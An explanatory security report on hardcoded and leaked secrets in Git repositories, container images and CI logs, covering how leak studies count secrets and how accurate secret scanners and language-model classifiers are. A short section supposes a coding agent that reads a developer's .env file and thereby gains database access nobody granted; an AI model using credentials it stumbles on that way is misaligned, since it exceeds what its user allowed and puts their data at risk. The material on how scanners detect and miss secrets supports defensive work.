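# Leaked and hardcoded secrets in code and configuration: what the measurements show and what they imply for AI agents

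## What a leaked secret is and how leaks are counted

In software security, a secret is a string that gives anyone who knows it access to a system. Passwords, private keys, tokens and API keys (strings that identify a customer to an online service) are all secrets. Programs need secrets to log in to other programs. A web shop, for example, has to open its database, charge cards through a payment company and write files to rented storage. A developer can have the program fetch each secret when it runs, or can write the secret directly into the code or a configuration file. A secret written into a file this way is called a hardcoded secret, and anyone who gets a copy of the file also gets the access it grants.

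Anyone who has the string can use it. A database server compares the password it receives with the one on record and opens the connection if they match. A match doesn't show whether the sender is the shop, a former contractor or a stranger who found the file. *Pushed by Accident* (Krause, Klemmer and colleagues, 2023) describes a leak at Toyota in 2017, when somebody published a hardcoded credential for a data server on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code. The credential gave attackers a way to control the online car accounts of 296,019 customers, and Toyota took more than five years to invalidate it.

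Revoking a credential makes it stop working, and rotating it replaces it with a new one. Until one of these happens, the possible damage from a leak depends on the credential's scope, which is the set of actions and resources it permits.

Leaks on GitHub first drew wide attention in 2013, when people searched the site and found thousands of keys and passwords. Academics and scanning companies have since published counts of these leaks ranging from a few hundred thousand to tens of millions, and much of that variation comes from counting different things.

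### One password, four places

Take an invented case. A developer is building a web shop whose database has the password plum-Kettle-42. She puts it in an environment file, a text file usually named .env that holds a program's settings and often its secrets:

```
DATABASE_URL=postgresql://shop:plum-Kettle-42@db.example.com/orders
```

So far this is reasonable practice, since the password stays out of the code. But she forgets to tell Git, the program that tracks versions of her project, to ignore the file. She then adds everything in the folder to Git, commits, and uploads the result to a public GitHub repository.

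GitHub's push protection blocks an upload containing a secret it recognises unless the developer overrides the block. It has been on by default for public repositories since February 2024, but it probably would not have helped her. Database connection strings like hers fall under patterns that stay off unless an organisation turns them on, according to *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026), a study by Truffle Security, which sells a secret scanner.

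Two days later she notices, deletes .env and commits again. The file vanishes from the project page, but the password stays in the repository's history. GitHub's *Commits are snapshots, not diffs* (2020) explains that a Git commit is a snapshot of the whole project, so her deletion only adds a newer snapshot without the file. Anyone who clones (downloads) the repository gets both snapshots, because a clone includes every version of every file. In an example from *Maintenance and Data Recovery*, a chapter of Git's manual, a project of about 2 KB still takes up almost 5 MB after an archive of about 5 MB is added and then deleted in the next commit. A fourteen-character password stays for the same reason and is much harder to notice.

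She can rewrite the history, which means replacing the commit that introduced the file and every commit after it. But the old commits can survive in other people's clones, in forks (copies of the repository under other accounts), in cached pages and in pull requests that refer to them, as GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* warns. A colleague with an old clone can also upload the password again by accident. GitHub's instructions therefore begin with revoking or rotating the secret, after which rewriting the history may not be worth the trouble. Rewriting seems to be rare in any case. *How Bad Can It Git?* (Meli, McNiece and Reaves, 2019) monitored repositories whose owners had removed a secret in a later commit, and none of them had rewritten the history.

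The developer has also packed the shop into a container image, a layered file system that holds a program and everything it needs to run. Her build recipe copies the whole project folder in one step and deletes .env in the next. Each step produces a layer that records which files were added, changed or removed, and nobody can alter a layer once it exists (Docker, *Understanding the image layers*). The running shop therefore shows no .env, but the earlier layer still contains it, and everyone who downloads the image receives that layer. Docker's *SecretsUsedInArgOrEnv* warns that build settings also persist in the final image, so putting the password in one would not have been safer. She is unlikely to notice the mistake, because people who build images have no easy tool for seeing which files they have added (Dahlmanns, Sander and colleagues, 2023, *Secrets Revealed in Container Images*).

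The fourth copy of the password comes from testing. A continuous integration (CI) runner is a machine that builds and tests code automatically and leaves a text record called a build log. One of the shop's tests fails to reach the database and prints the full connection string in its error message, so anyone with permission to read the log can find the password. Runners also hold other secrets, and according to *Automatic Security Assessment of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2022), each run on GitHub's CI service starts with a new token for the repository and any keys and passwords the owners have stored for the job.

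Changing the password on the database server makes all four copies worthless at once. Deleting files does not.

### The steps of a count

A count of leaks like this one depends on which files are scanned. A scan of Git repositories misses the image and the log, and if it covers only current files, it also misses the deleted .env. Truffle Security scanned 224 million public repositories, but only the main branch of each as it stood when a crawler copied it, without the commit history.

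A scanner then flags candidates, which are strings that might be secrets but have not yet been checked. Specific secrets are easy to spot because they have a provider's recognisable format. An Amazon access key ID, for instance, is AKIA followed by sixteen capital letters or digits. Generic secrets, which include most passwords, have no such format, so a scanner has to guess from the surrounding text and from how random the string looks. Meli and colleagues left passwords out of their study for this reason, so their totals would not have included plum-Kettle-42. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), the annual report of another company that sells secret scanning, includes generic secrets, which made up nearly 45% of what it found in 2025.

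Precision and recall measure how well a scanner flags secrets. Precision is the share of flagged strings that are real secrets, and recall is the share of real secrets that the scanner flags. If files contain 30 secrets and a scanner flags 20 strings, 15 of them real secrets, its precision is 75% and its recall is 50%. Scanners vary a good deal on both measures.

Next comes a filter on form, to throw out placeholders and other junk. Meli and colleagues used three checks. One was Shannon entropy, a measure of how varied a string's characters are:

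H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string taken up by character i. Eight copies of the letter A score 0 bits, and eight different characters score 3 bits. The researchers dropped any candidate whose entropy was more than three standard deviations from the average for its type. They also dropped candidates containing a common English word of five letters or more, or a run of at least four characters such as AAAA or ABCD. These rules suit machine-generated keys but would work badly for passwords people choose, because a good password may contain a common word. A scanner looking for connection strings also needs different rules, such as requiring a user name, a password and a server address that are not obvious placeholders. A candidate that passes checks of its form is a well-formed secret, but nobody has yet tested whether it works.

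Studies differ in whether they remove duplicates before or after filtering. A unique secret counts once by its value, however many copies exist, and each place it appears is an occurrence.

The last step is to present the credential to the service that issued it. If the service accepts it, the credential is live. Many studies skip this step. Meli and colleagues refused to test any key, even harmlessly, because a test might run up a bill for the owner or use up the owner's quota. Truffle Security did test credentials, in July 2026. The 543,699 in the title of its study is the number of unique live credentials, which appeared 1,103,438 times in total. These sources also use the word "valid" differently. Meli and colleagues use it to mean well-formed, while GitGuardian's figures for "valid" secrets generally refer to credentials that still work.

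In the GitHub search half of the Meli study, nearly six months of searching produced 4,394,476 files, of which 307,461 contained at least one candidate secret. Those files contained 403,258 candidate strings. Removing duplicates reduced these to 134,887, and filtering left 133,934.

Suppose a scanner searches the full history of ten repositories. It finds the shop's password in the old .env file and in three other projects, where colleagues had pasted the same settings. It also flags a payment key that its owner revoked last month, a dummy key copied from a manual, and a private key generated for a software test.

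| String | Candidates (all occurrences) | Well-formed occurrences | Unique well-formed secrets | Live credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database password | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Revoked payment key | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Dummy key from a manual | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Private key for a software test | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10** | **7** | **3** | **1** |

Ten, seven, three and one are all accurate counts, provided the report states what each one counts. The zeros in the last column also mean different things. The payment company rejected its key, whereas the test key has no issuing service that could check it. A count of live credentials therefore leaves out the test key, even though it has not been shown to be harmless. GitGuardian reports 1.3 million secrets on its customers' platform that it cannot check.

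The count also depends on which files the scanner reads. If it had read only current files, it would have missed the old .env and found nine candidates. It would still have counted one live credential because of the colleagues' copies. Without those copies, it would have reported none, even though the password still worked on the database.

### Denominators, stocks and flows

Suppose the ten repositories contain 700 commits and 350 files, including deleted ones. Suppose also that each of the seven well-formed occurrences is in its own file and was added in its own commit, and that the seven are spread over five repositories. The same leaks then affect 1% of commits, 2% of files and 50% of repositories. A repository is counted if any commit ever made to it leaked a secret, so the repository rate will normally be the highest of the three.

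Published leak rates use different denominators. GitGuardian found an exposed credential in 1.5% of public commits in 2025 and at least one hardcoded secret in 5.6% of the public repositories it monitored. Truffle Security counts only live credentials and found 11.62 per million files last changed in 2025. Dahlmanns and colleagues found secrets in 8.5% of the container images they scanned. Since many images share layers, the same secret can appear in many of them, which raises that percentage without adding any unique secrets.

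Per-machine figures are especially sensitive to duplicates. GitGuardian analysed data from 6,943 machines that a piece of malware had compromised, and found 294,842 occurrences of 33,185 unique secrets. That is about 42 occurrences per machine, but only about 4.8 unique secrets per machine if no secret appeared on more than one machine.

Leak counts also differ in the time they cover. GitGuardian's best-known number, 28.65 million for 2025, is a yearly flow of new secrets in public commits, whether or not they still work. Truffle Security's 543,699 is a stock of credentials in one collection of files that still worked on one date, half of which had been exposed for more than 784 days. The stock is much smaller than a single year's flow, but it excludes credentials that failed the test or that Truffle Security could not test, those that survive only in Git history, and those that leaked after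 the crawl closed in August 2025.

When both are counted the same way, the stock of leaked credentials that still work can easily be larger than the number leaked each year. If 100 working credentials leak each year and owners revoke a fifth of the stock each year, the stock grows until it reaches 500, when yearly revocations equal new leaks. Slower revocation makes the stock larger even if developers leak no more than before.

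Counts of secrets leaked in the same year can also differ. GitHub reported more than 39 million secrets leaked across its site in 2024, while GitGuardian now reports about 21 million in public commits that year. The companies use different detectors, and GitGuardian has reprocessed its figures back to 2021 with a stricter filter, so the gap does not show that either miscounted.

### Why software that runs commands changes the picture

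An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by choosing actions, such as opening a file or running a command, and using each result to choose the next. Developers increasingly run agents on their own machines, which GitGuardian notes gives the agents access to terminals, files, environment variables and credential stores. Agents also bring new settings files, such as the configuration for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. GitGuardian found setup guides for popular tools that show the API key typed directly into this configuration.

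Suppose the shop's developer asks an agent to fix the failing database test. The agent opens .env to see why the connection fails, and now has the password and a terminal to use it in. The developer never decided to give it access to the orders database. It got access because of where it was running and what it could read there, which security researchers call ambient authority. How often an agent would find working credentials this way depends on how many are within its reach, so rates per repository or per machine are more useful here than a yearly total for all of GitHub. What the agent could do with this password depends on the account's permissions. A read-only account would let it look at the orders, while the account the shop itself uses can probably delete them.

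## How accurate secret scanners are

A scanner has to find a few secrets among a very large number of harmless strings. Most scanners combine several methods, each of which misses different kinds of secret.

### How a scanner picks out secrets

The simplest method is a fixed pattern. The one for an Amazon access key ID, AKIA followed by sixteen capital letters or digits, takes one line in the notation that programmers call a regular expression:

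```
AKIA[0-9A-Z]{16}
```

The scanner flags all text that matches a pattern. Harmless strings rarely match by accident, since only about one in 1.7 million random strings of capitals and digits begins with AKIA. But a pattern checks only a string's form. Basak, Cox and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* that a common pattern for keys to the payment service Stripe also matches a dummy key made of sk_live_ and a row of ones. Scanners that rely on patterns also miss keys from any provider their rules leave out, and the maintainers of one scanner in the study had not updated its rules since August 2021.

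Passwords have no fixed form, so scanners look for nearby words that suggest a secret, such as a variable name ending in "key" or "token". Loose keyword rules can both raise false alarms and miss real secrets. One that Basak and colleagues examined flagged the placeholder "testkey" and missed real keys when the word was in a different position or absent. Requiring a specific format as well as a keyword can help, but it doesn't always. A rule for GitLab tokens that looked for 20 to 22 characters of the right kind near the word "gitlab" flagged "add-a-file-using-the-" in the address of a GitLab help page. Keyword rules also do poorly on ordinary prose. *Agent skills*, packages of instructions and scripts for AI agents, can contain credentials in their natural-language instructions, and *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) lists these instructions among the places that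 existing detectors do not cover.

Shannon entropy, which Meli and colleagues used as one of their three filters, needs neither a format nor a keyword, because it depends only on how varied a string's characters are. In the random-looking string k7Qz2vXp9LmT, all twelve characters differ, so each has a share of 1/12 and H = log₂ 12 = 3.58 bits. The word "notification" also has twelve letters, but i appears three times and n, o and t appear twice each:

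H = (3/12) log₂ 4 + 3 × (2/12) log₂ 6 + 3 × (1/12) log₂ 12 = 0.50 + 1.29 + 0.90 = 2.69 bits

The open-source scanner Gitleaks has a cutoff of 3.5 bits for generic secrets, so it would keep the random string and drop the word.

That cutoff rules out short passwords. A string of n characters can score at most log₂ n, so nothing under twelve characters can reach 3.5, however random it is. In *Tales from the Git*, Lykousas and Patsakis (2023) collected 439,204 distinct passwords that developers had apparently made up themselves and hardcoded on GitHub, and 53% had ten characters or fewer. The web shop's password, plum-Kettle-42, is long enough but scores only 3.24, so it would also miss the cutoff.

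Long strings can cause false alarms even when they are ordinary text. Basak and colleagues compare ThisIsAReallyLongString with a random-looking string of 47 characters, and the two have nearly the same Shannon entropy, 4.09 and 4.12. Git commit identifiers also cause many false alarms because they look random but aren't secret.

Entropy ignores the order of characters, so a word scores the same as any jumble of its letters. In *Rare Not Random*, Rice, who created Gitleaks, proposes a measure that takes order into account. It divides a string's length by the number of pieces that a language model's *tokenizer* splits it into. Tokenizers keep common words whole but split unfamiliar strings into small pieces, so the measure treats any string that scores under 2.5 as a likely secret. It flags the weak password mcjrx4, which has six characters and splits into four pieces, for a score of 1.5.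 The password's entropy of 2.58 would have been too low to flag it.

Rice tested both measures on CredData, a labelled collection of strings from real repositories. The entropy cutoff kept 70.4% of the real secrets with a precision of 21.1%, and the tokenizer measure kept 98.6% with a precision of 57.3%. The comparison somewhat favors the tokenizer measure, because Rice chose its cutoff of 2.5 after looking at the same data. The tokenizer measure also does badly on passwords such as "password123" and on passphrases, which look like ordinary language.

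Machine-learned classifiers learn rules from labelled examples. Lykousas and Patsakis adapted one that consists of two neural networks. The first takes the few lines of code around a name that suggests a login and classifies them by type, such as a database or mail login. The second classifies the string itself as a password, a machine-generated secret or ordinary text. In a hand-checked sample of 2,000 snippets, the second network had an average F1 score of 98.1%. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if both are high.

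A classifier can still depend heavily on context. In *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) tested a small model that marks personal data and secrets in text. On synthetic examples, it found 70.8% of secrets when a phrase just before the string explained what it was, 41.6% when the phrase came just after, and 36.1% when there was no explanation.

### SecretBench

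To measure a scanner's precision and recall, researchers need files in which the real secrets are already marked. Basak, Neil and colleagues (2023) built such a collection, *SecretBench*, from 818 public GitHub repositories. They searched the repositories with 761 patterns, using Gitleaks and another open-source scanner, TruffleHog, and found 97,479 candidates. Two of the researchers then labelled each candidate by hand as real or not. Their agreement was 0.86 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

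The researchers judged 15,084 of the candidates (15.5%) to be real secrets. Of these, 4,457 are distinct, because the same secret often appears in several files and commits. They did not test whether any of the secrets worked.

| Kind of secret | Candidates | Real | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key and secret | 5,162 | 4,529 | 88% |
| Generic secret | 439 | 334 | 76% |
| Private key | 8,584 | 5,789 | 67% |
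| Authentication key and token | 5,833 | 3,569 | 61% |
| Username | 96 | 27 | 28% |
| Password | 705 | 150 | 21% |
| Database and server URL | 9,970 | 162 | 1.6% |
| Other | 66,690 | 524 | 0.8% |

Passwords make up just 1% of the real secrets in SecretBench, but generic secrets, which include most passwords, were nearly 45% of the total in GitGuardian's data for 2025. A scanner could therefore do very well on SecretBench and still miss most passwords. The benchmark also contains only what Gitleaks or TruffleHog flagged, so nobody can use it to count the secrets that both tools missed.

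### Nine scanners in 2023

Basak and colleagues ran nine scanners on the 818 repositories and compared the alerts with the SecretBench labels. They measured recall in two ways. The stricter measure requires a scanner to report a secret in the right commit, file and line. The looser one counts each distinct secret once per repository and accepts a report from anywhere in that repository. "Commercial X" is a product whose maker did not want to be named.

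| Scanner | Alerts | Precision | Recall, exact place | Recall, distinct secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's scanner | 1,721 | 75% | 3% | 36% |
| Gitleaks | 45,932 | 46% | 86% | 88% |
| Commercial X | 86,607 | 25% | 22% | 48% |
| ggshield (GitGuardian) | 167,046 | 19% | 23% | 46% |
| TruffleHog (Truffle Security) | 90,982 | 6% | 31% | 52% |
| git-secrets | 94,491 | 5% | 4% | 21% |
| Repo-supervisor | 181,310 | 2% | not measurable | 17% |
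| Whispers | 416,516 | 1% | 1% | 38% |
| SpectralOps | 1,547,994 | under 1% | not measurable | 67% |

These scanner versions are old, so the figures shouldn't guide the choice of a scanner today. But they show that tools can differ widely on the same files, since SpectralOps produced about 900 times as many alerts as GitHub's scanner.

Gitleaks probably scores higher here than it should, because its own output helped build the benchmark. The other tools may score too low, because any real secret they found that Gitleaks and TruffleHog had both missed was unlabeled and counted as a false alarm.

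The scanners also found different kinds of secrets. TruffleHog found 98% of the distinct database and server URLs and Gitleaks found 41%, but for passwords Gitleaks found 85% and TruffleHog 17%. Gitleaks found only 18% of the distinct real secrets that ggshield reported. Some misses came from deliberate choices, such as ggshield skipping HTML files to avoid false alarms, although HTML was among the five file types with the most real secrets.

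TruffleHog can also check a candidate secret with the service that issued it. When Basak and colleagues set it to report only secrets that passed this check, its alerts fell from almost 100,000 to 611 and its precision rose from 6% to 90%. The remaining false alerts included dummy server addresses.

### Detection with language models

A person can often tell a real key from a placeholder by reading the surrounding code, and a language model may be able to do the same. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (Rahman, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) tested this on SecretBench. Pattern matching produced the candidates, and a model classified each one using a 200-character window of surrounding code. The test set had 1,500 real secrets and 1,500 non-secrets.

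OpenAI's GPT-4o had an F1 score of 84.3% and DeepSeek-V3 had 83.8% with no worked examples in the prompt. Adding a few examples raised these to 93.9% and 88.0%. Both models date from 2024, so the scores probably understate what current models can do. Five smaller open models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, scored between 34% and 52% without examples. Further training on 24,000 labelled candidates raised their scores to between 94.7% and 98.5%. The best, Llama 3.1 8B, missed 37 of the 1,500 real secrets and raised four false alarms.

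The baseline was weak, a hypothetical scanner that flags every candidate and so has 50% precision on a test set that is half secrets. Some of the 37 misses were arguable, because SecretBench labels certain Stripe test keys as secrets even though Stripe intends them to be visible to customers. Other misses were private keys too long to fit in the model's input.

Duplicates are a bigger problem. Rahman and colleagues split 15,000 of the benchmark's 15,084 real secrets into training, validation and test sets. Since only 4,457 are distinct, many of the test secrets must have had copies in the training set, and a model can get those right by remembering them.

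Soltaniani and Ghafari (2026), in *From Data Leak to Secret Misses*, compared the 200 characters on either side of each SecretBench candidate and found that 69.3% had exactly the same surroundings as at least one other candidate. They then trained four classifiers on the part of the benchmark written in seven programming languages and scored the classifiers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing.

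| Classifier | Duplicates left in | Exact duplicates removed | Tested only on unique code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT, fully trained | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| GraphCodeBERT, used only to extract features | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| LSTM, an older kind of neural network | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Random forest, a set of decision trees | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

The random forest found 86% of real secrets in the first test and 56% in the last. GraphCodeBERT, a neural network pretrained on code, declined the least when fully trained. It is also the most similar of the four to the models in the 2025 study, so the 98.5% may be only a few points too high. Nobody has rerun that test without the duplicates, however.

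Scanners can also score lower on text from a new source. Wahab, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Breach Prevention in Software Issue Reports*, looked for secrets in issue reports, where developers describe bugs and often paste in settings. Their best model reached an F1 of 94.5% on their benchmark, while their method scored 81.6% on issues from 178 real repositories.

De Bourcy and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's model caught 96.5% of the text belonging to secrets in CredData, with a precision of 74.7%. It often got the start or end of a secret wrong, and its F1 was 61.7% when they counted only exact matches. Gorijala (2026) reports in *SecretSifter* 79.8% recall and 86.8% precision for a scanner that uses patterns, keywords and entropy to find secrets in what websites send to a browser. Gorijala built both the scanner and the test, which has 198 values from one organisation's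 applications, including 40 identifiers that are not secret on their own.

Language models are much slower than the older methods, so it makes sense to use them only on candidates that a faster method has already picked. The models in the 2025 study took 0.19 seconds per candidate on a powerful graphics card, or about 53 hours for a million candidates. Rice's tokenizer measure takes about 12 microseconds per string.

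GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* describes using a language model to review candidates from GitHub's AI-based detector. The model relies on a few facts about how the code uses each value, such as whether it goes into a login header. In a test on alerts that customers had confirmed as false, this step removed 75.76% of them. The test included no real secrets, so it couldn't show how many of those the step would also remove, and GitHub gives no figure for that.

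### Correcting a raw count

If a scanner's precision and recall are known, they can turn the number of flagged strings into an estimate of the number of real secrets. Suppose the scanner flags F strings with precision P and recall R, and the files contain N real secrets. By the definition of precision, F × P of the flagged strings are real. By the definition of recall, the scanner found N × R real secrets. These are the same strings, so F × P = N × R, and therefore:

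N = F × P / R

Rice ran several versions of Betterleaks, a successor to Gitleaks, on CredData. One filters mainly with the tokenizer measure, and another uses entropy instead.

| Version | Flagged | Real among them | Precision | Recall | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer measure | 11,827 | 10,796 | 91.28% | 87.25% | 12,374 |
| Entropy | 9,539 | 8,498 | 89.09% | 68.68% | 12,374 |

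The raw counts differ by 2,288, but the corrected counts necessarily agree because Rice measured precision and recall on these same files. The tokenizer version's raw count is within 5% of the true number of secrets only because its 1,031 false alarms offset most of the 1,578 secrets it missed.

The formula works only if precision and recall are measured in the same unit, and in the 2023 comparison they aren't. Precision there is a share of alerts, several of which can concern one secret, while recall is a share of the secrets in the benchmark. With Gitleaks's figures, the formula gives about 24,500 real secrets in a collection that has 15,084. The estimate is also sensitive to small errors in recall when recall is low, so dividing by 2% instead of 3% raises it by half.

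### Why precision doesn't carry over to other files

Applying the correction to new files is harder, because precision depends on how common real secrets are in them. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged four of 1,500 non-secrets (0.27%). Its precision was 99.7% on this test, which had as many secrets as non-secrets.

Now suppose the same model gets 100,000 candidates of which only 100 are real, and makes errors at the same rates. It finds about 98 of the real ones. It also flags 0.27% of the other 99,900, which is about 266 false alarms. Precision drops to 27%, although the model is no worse at its job. In general, if s is the share of candidates that are real and f is the false-alarm rate:

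P = R × s / (R × s + f × (1 − s))

| Share of candidates that are real | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (the test set) | 99.7% |
| 15.5% (all of SecretBench) | 98.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 27% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.5% |

The lower rows are rough estimates because they rest on only four false alarms. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one to ten per 1,500, and at 1 in 1,000, precision would then be between 13% and 57%.

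Using the test set's precision in the correction would greatly overestimate the number of real secrets. The model flags about 364 of the 100,000 candidates, and 364 × 0.997 / 0.975 gives 372 real secrets when there are 100. The share of real secrets can vary this much within a single collection. In SecretBench, it ranges from 0.8% to 88%. A precision figure measured mostly on API keys is therefore a poor guide to the precision of a scan that finds mostly database addresses.

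Precision on new files is fairly easy to measure, because people can label a random sample of what the scanner flagged. Recall takes far more work. In the example above, the model misses two or three secrets among more than 99,000 candidates it doesn't flag, so someone would have to label about 40,000 of those to expect to find one.

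## Academic scans of public GitHub repositories

By 2015, thieves were taking API keys from public repositories and running their own programs at the owners' expense. Sinha, Saha and colleagues (2015) compared several ways of finding such keys in *Detecting and Mitigating Secret-Key Leaks in Source Code Repositories*. They searched the Java files of 84 GitHub projects for Amazon keys, using patterns and light code analysis. The sample can show whether a detection method works, but it is too small to show how common leaks are across GitHub.

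Meli and colleagues studied the same question four years later, scanning billions of files for 19 types of secret. Several later scans use parts of their method.

### Nineteen types of secret, two sources of files

The researchers first needed secrets they could recognise reliably. They picked about 50 well-known online services whose keys could do damage if leaked, and created ten sets of credentials at each to see whether the strings shared a format. Eleven of the services had distinctive formats, which gave 15 types of API credential. The researchers also included four types of private key, all of which begin with a standard header line, for a total of 19 types of secret.

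They then collected files in two ways. First, they queried GitHub's search service every half hour from 31 October 2017 to 20 April 2018. Some queries were for general terms such as "api_key", and others were for the start of a known format, such as AKIA. The service didn't accept patterns, so they downloaded the results and ran their patterns on them. To see what they missed between queries, they compared the half-hourly results with those of nonstop querying over three days. The half-hourly schedule caught 98.9% of the files. That percentage covers only files their queries could return, which excluded files of 384 KB or more because GitHub didn't index them.

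The study's best-known number, a median of 20 seconds, comes from a separate test. Once a minute for a day, the researchers uploaded a known random string and timed how long it took to appear in search. The times ranged from half a second to over four minutes. A developer who uploads a key by mistake therefore typically has well under a minute before someone who searches constantly could find it.

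The second source was a snapshot from 4 April 2018 of 3,374,973 repositories with open-source licences, about 13% of all public repositories at the time. It held 2.3 billion files, and here the researchers could run their patterns on the contents directly. The two sources had only 3.5% of their unique secrets in common. Together they produced 201,642:

| Type | Unique secrets | Share |
|---|---|---|
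| Google API key | 85,311 | 42% |
| Google OAuth ID | 47,814 | 24% |
| RSA private key | 37,781 | 19% |
| Other private keys | 14,844 | 7% |
| Twitter access token | 7,935 | 4% |
| Amazon access key ID | 4,648 | 2% |
| All other API credentials | 3,309 | 2% |

The total of 201,642 appears to be the number of candidates before filtering by entropy, words and patterns. It equals the 134,887 unique candidates from the search plus the 73,799 from the snapshot, minus the 7,044 in both. This makes little difference, because the filters removed fewer than 1% of the candidates.

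It isn't clear that the filters helped. Meli and colleagues checked them on RSA keys, whose internal structure lets a program tell whether a key is intact. Of 25,437 RSA keys from the search, 67 were broken. The filters removed 17 of those but also 452 intact keys, so accepting every match would have been more accurate. The researchers concluded that the patterns alone were enough for most types of secret because the formats are so distinctive.

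In the 2019 study, 99.29% of the unique candidates from the search passed the same filters. Rahman and colleagues cite the study as detecting secrets "with an accuracy of 99.29%", but measuring accuracy would have required a list of the real secrets, which nobody had.

Meli and colleagues report a median of 1,793 unique candidates a day and write that developers leak thousands of new, unique secrets daily. But their 172-day search found 134,887 different strings in total, an average of about 780 new ones a day. If half of those days had each brought 1,793 or more new strings, those days alone would have produced over 154,000. The daily figure probably counts a string again when it turns up on another day, in a changed file or a copy.

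### One repository in 65

Because the snapshot wasn't selected by keyword, it allows an estimate of how common leaks are. The patterns matched something in 52,117 of the repositories:

52,117 / 3,374,973 = 1.54%

By file the rate is tiny, about one file in 23,000.

The true share of repositories with a hardcoded secret must be higher than 1.5%. The researchers looked for only 19 types of secret, leaving out all passwords and any API key without a distinctive format. The snapshot also misses secrets that developers had already deleted. Repositories with a licence are more likely to be mature projects that their owners meant to share, so the rest of GitHub may well have a higher share with secrets.

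However, the share of repositories with a *harmful* leak could be below 1.5%. Nearly half of all RSA key occurrences came from the most common 0.1% of keys. These keys appeared in many different owners' repositories and were probably test keys, but every project that copied one counts towards the 1.5%.

### From 240 strings to 89 percent

Meli and colleagues tested no credentials, so they estimated from context how many of the secrets they found were sensitive, meaning that the leak was unintentional and put the owner at risk. They drew a random sample of 240 candidates, with 120 Amazon keys and 120 RSA keys. Half of each group appeared under a single owner and half under several. Two researchers looked at each candidate on GitHub and judged its sensitivity from the surrounding project. They agreed on 88.8% of the judgments, and a third researcher helped settle the rest.

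| | Sensitive, single owner | Sensitive, several owners |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon keys | 55 of 60 | 40 of 60 |
| RSA keys | 45 of 60 | 23 of 60 |

About 94% of unique secrets had a single owner, so the left column matters much more. After excluding strings they couldn't classify, the researchers estimated that 93.74% of API credentials and 76.24% of private keys were sensitive. Weighting these figures by the number of each found gave an overall estimate of 89.10%.

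This assumes that Amazon keys are typical of all 15 types of API credential, although they made up only 3% of the API credentials in the collection. Google's two types made up 89%. One of them, the OAuth ID, identifies an application to Google, and the researchers acknowledge that people often don't consider it secret. If none of the OAuth IDs counted as sensitive, the estimated share of sensitive secrets overall would drop from 89% to about 67%. The RSA half of the sample is more representative, since RSA keys made up 72% of the private keys.

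The sample is also small. With 55 of 60, the true rate for single-owner Amazon keys could plausibly be from 82% to 96%. A key that looks sensitive to a careful reader may also have stopped working years ago. Only the later studies that tested credentials could detect this.

### Secrets that leak in pairs

Some credentials are of little use on their own. An Amazon access key ID works only with a second string, the secret access key, and a Google OAuth ID can't be used for anything privileged without an OAuth secret. In principle, this should limit the damage when only one half leaks.

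Developers who leak one half of a two-part credential tend to leak the other half too. The second half often has no recognisable format, but a scanner that has found the first can search nearby with a looser pattern. Meli and colleagues searched the five lines before and after each first half. For all five credential types they checked, at least 80% of the files from the search also had a matching second string, and for Google OAuth IDs it was nearly 90%. The rates were lower in the snapshot. Some of the pairs may be false, because a looser pattern can match an unrelated string. Still, high rates make sense, since a program needs both halves to log in and a developer who hardcodes one has little reason to treat the other differently.

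Android developers sign their apps with a private key, which they keep in a password-protected file called a keystore. *A Longitudinal Study of Android Apps Signing Key Protection* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 56,510 keystores by searching GitHub every month from April 2023 to August 2024. For 46,619 of them (82.5%), the password was in plain text in the same repository. The most common passwords were "android", "password" and "123456".

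These researchers could check their pairs without accessing anyone's account, because they only had to try each password on its keystore. Copies inflate the 82.5%. The keystores they opened held 6,602 signing keys, and the whole collection had 11,526 unique keys, so the share by unique key is at most 57%. They also found their repositories by searching for build files that mention settings such as "storePassword", which favours projects likely to have a password nearby.

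Database passwords fit the same pattern, since anyone who finds a connection string like the web shop's can log in if the server accepts outside connections.

### Who leaks, and what they do about it

To check whether leaks come mainly from beginners with abandoned hobby projects, Meli and colleagues compared 95,456 repositories that had leaked a secret with 99,878 random ones. They used each repository's forks, watchers and contributors as signs of activity, and each contributor's number of public repositories and recent contributions as a rough measure of experience.

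The groups differed only slightly. The rank-biserial correlation, which is 0 when two groups rank alike and 1 when every member of one ranks above every member of the other, stayed below 0.21 for repositories and below 0.27 for developers. At 0.27, a random developer from the higher-ranking group would rank above a random one from the other group about 64% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Knowing a developer's experience would therefore help very little in predicting whether a project has leaked a secret. One set of Amazon credentials in the collection belonged to the website of a Western European government agency, and the developer who uploaded it claimed nearly ten years of experience.

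I would not lean on this comparison too heavily.

The researchers couldn't see who had uploaded each secret, so they counted every contributor to a leaking project. Forks made up 47.5% of the random repositories but 0.11% of the leaking ones. A fork starts out with all the original's files, including any secrets, so the low share among leaking repositories probably has more to do with which repositories GitHub's search returns than with how developers behave.

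Few owners remove the secrets they leak. From 4 April 2018, the researchers checked whether each newly found secret was still in the current version of its repository, hourly for the first day and daily after that. About 6% were gone within an hour, 12% after a day and 19% after 16 days. Most owners who remove a secret evidently notice it quickly, and the others may never notice. These figures don't measure how many credentials still worked, since some owners may have revoked a key but left it in the file.

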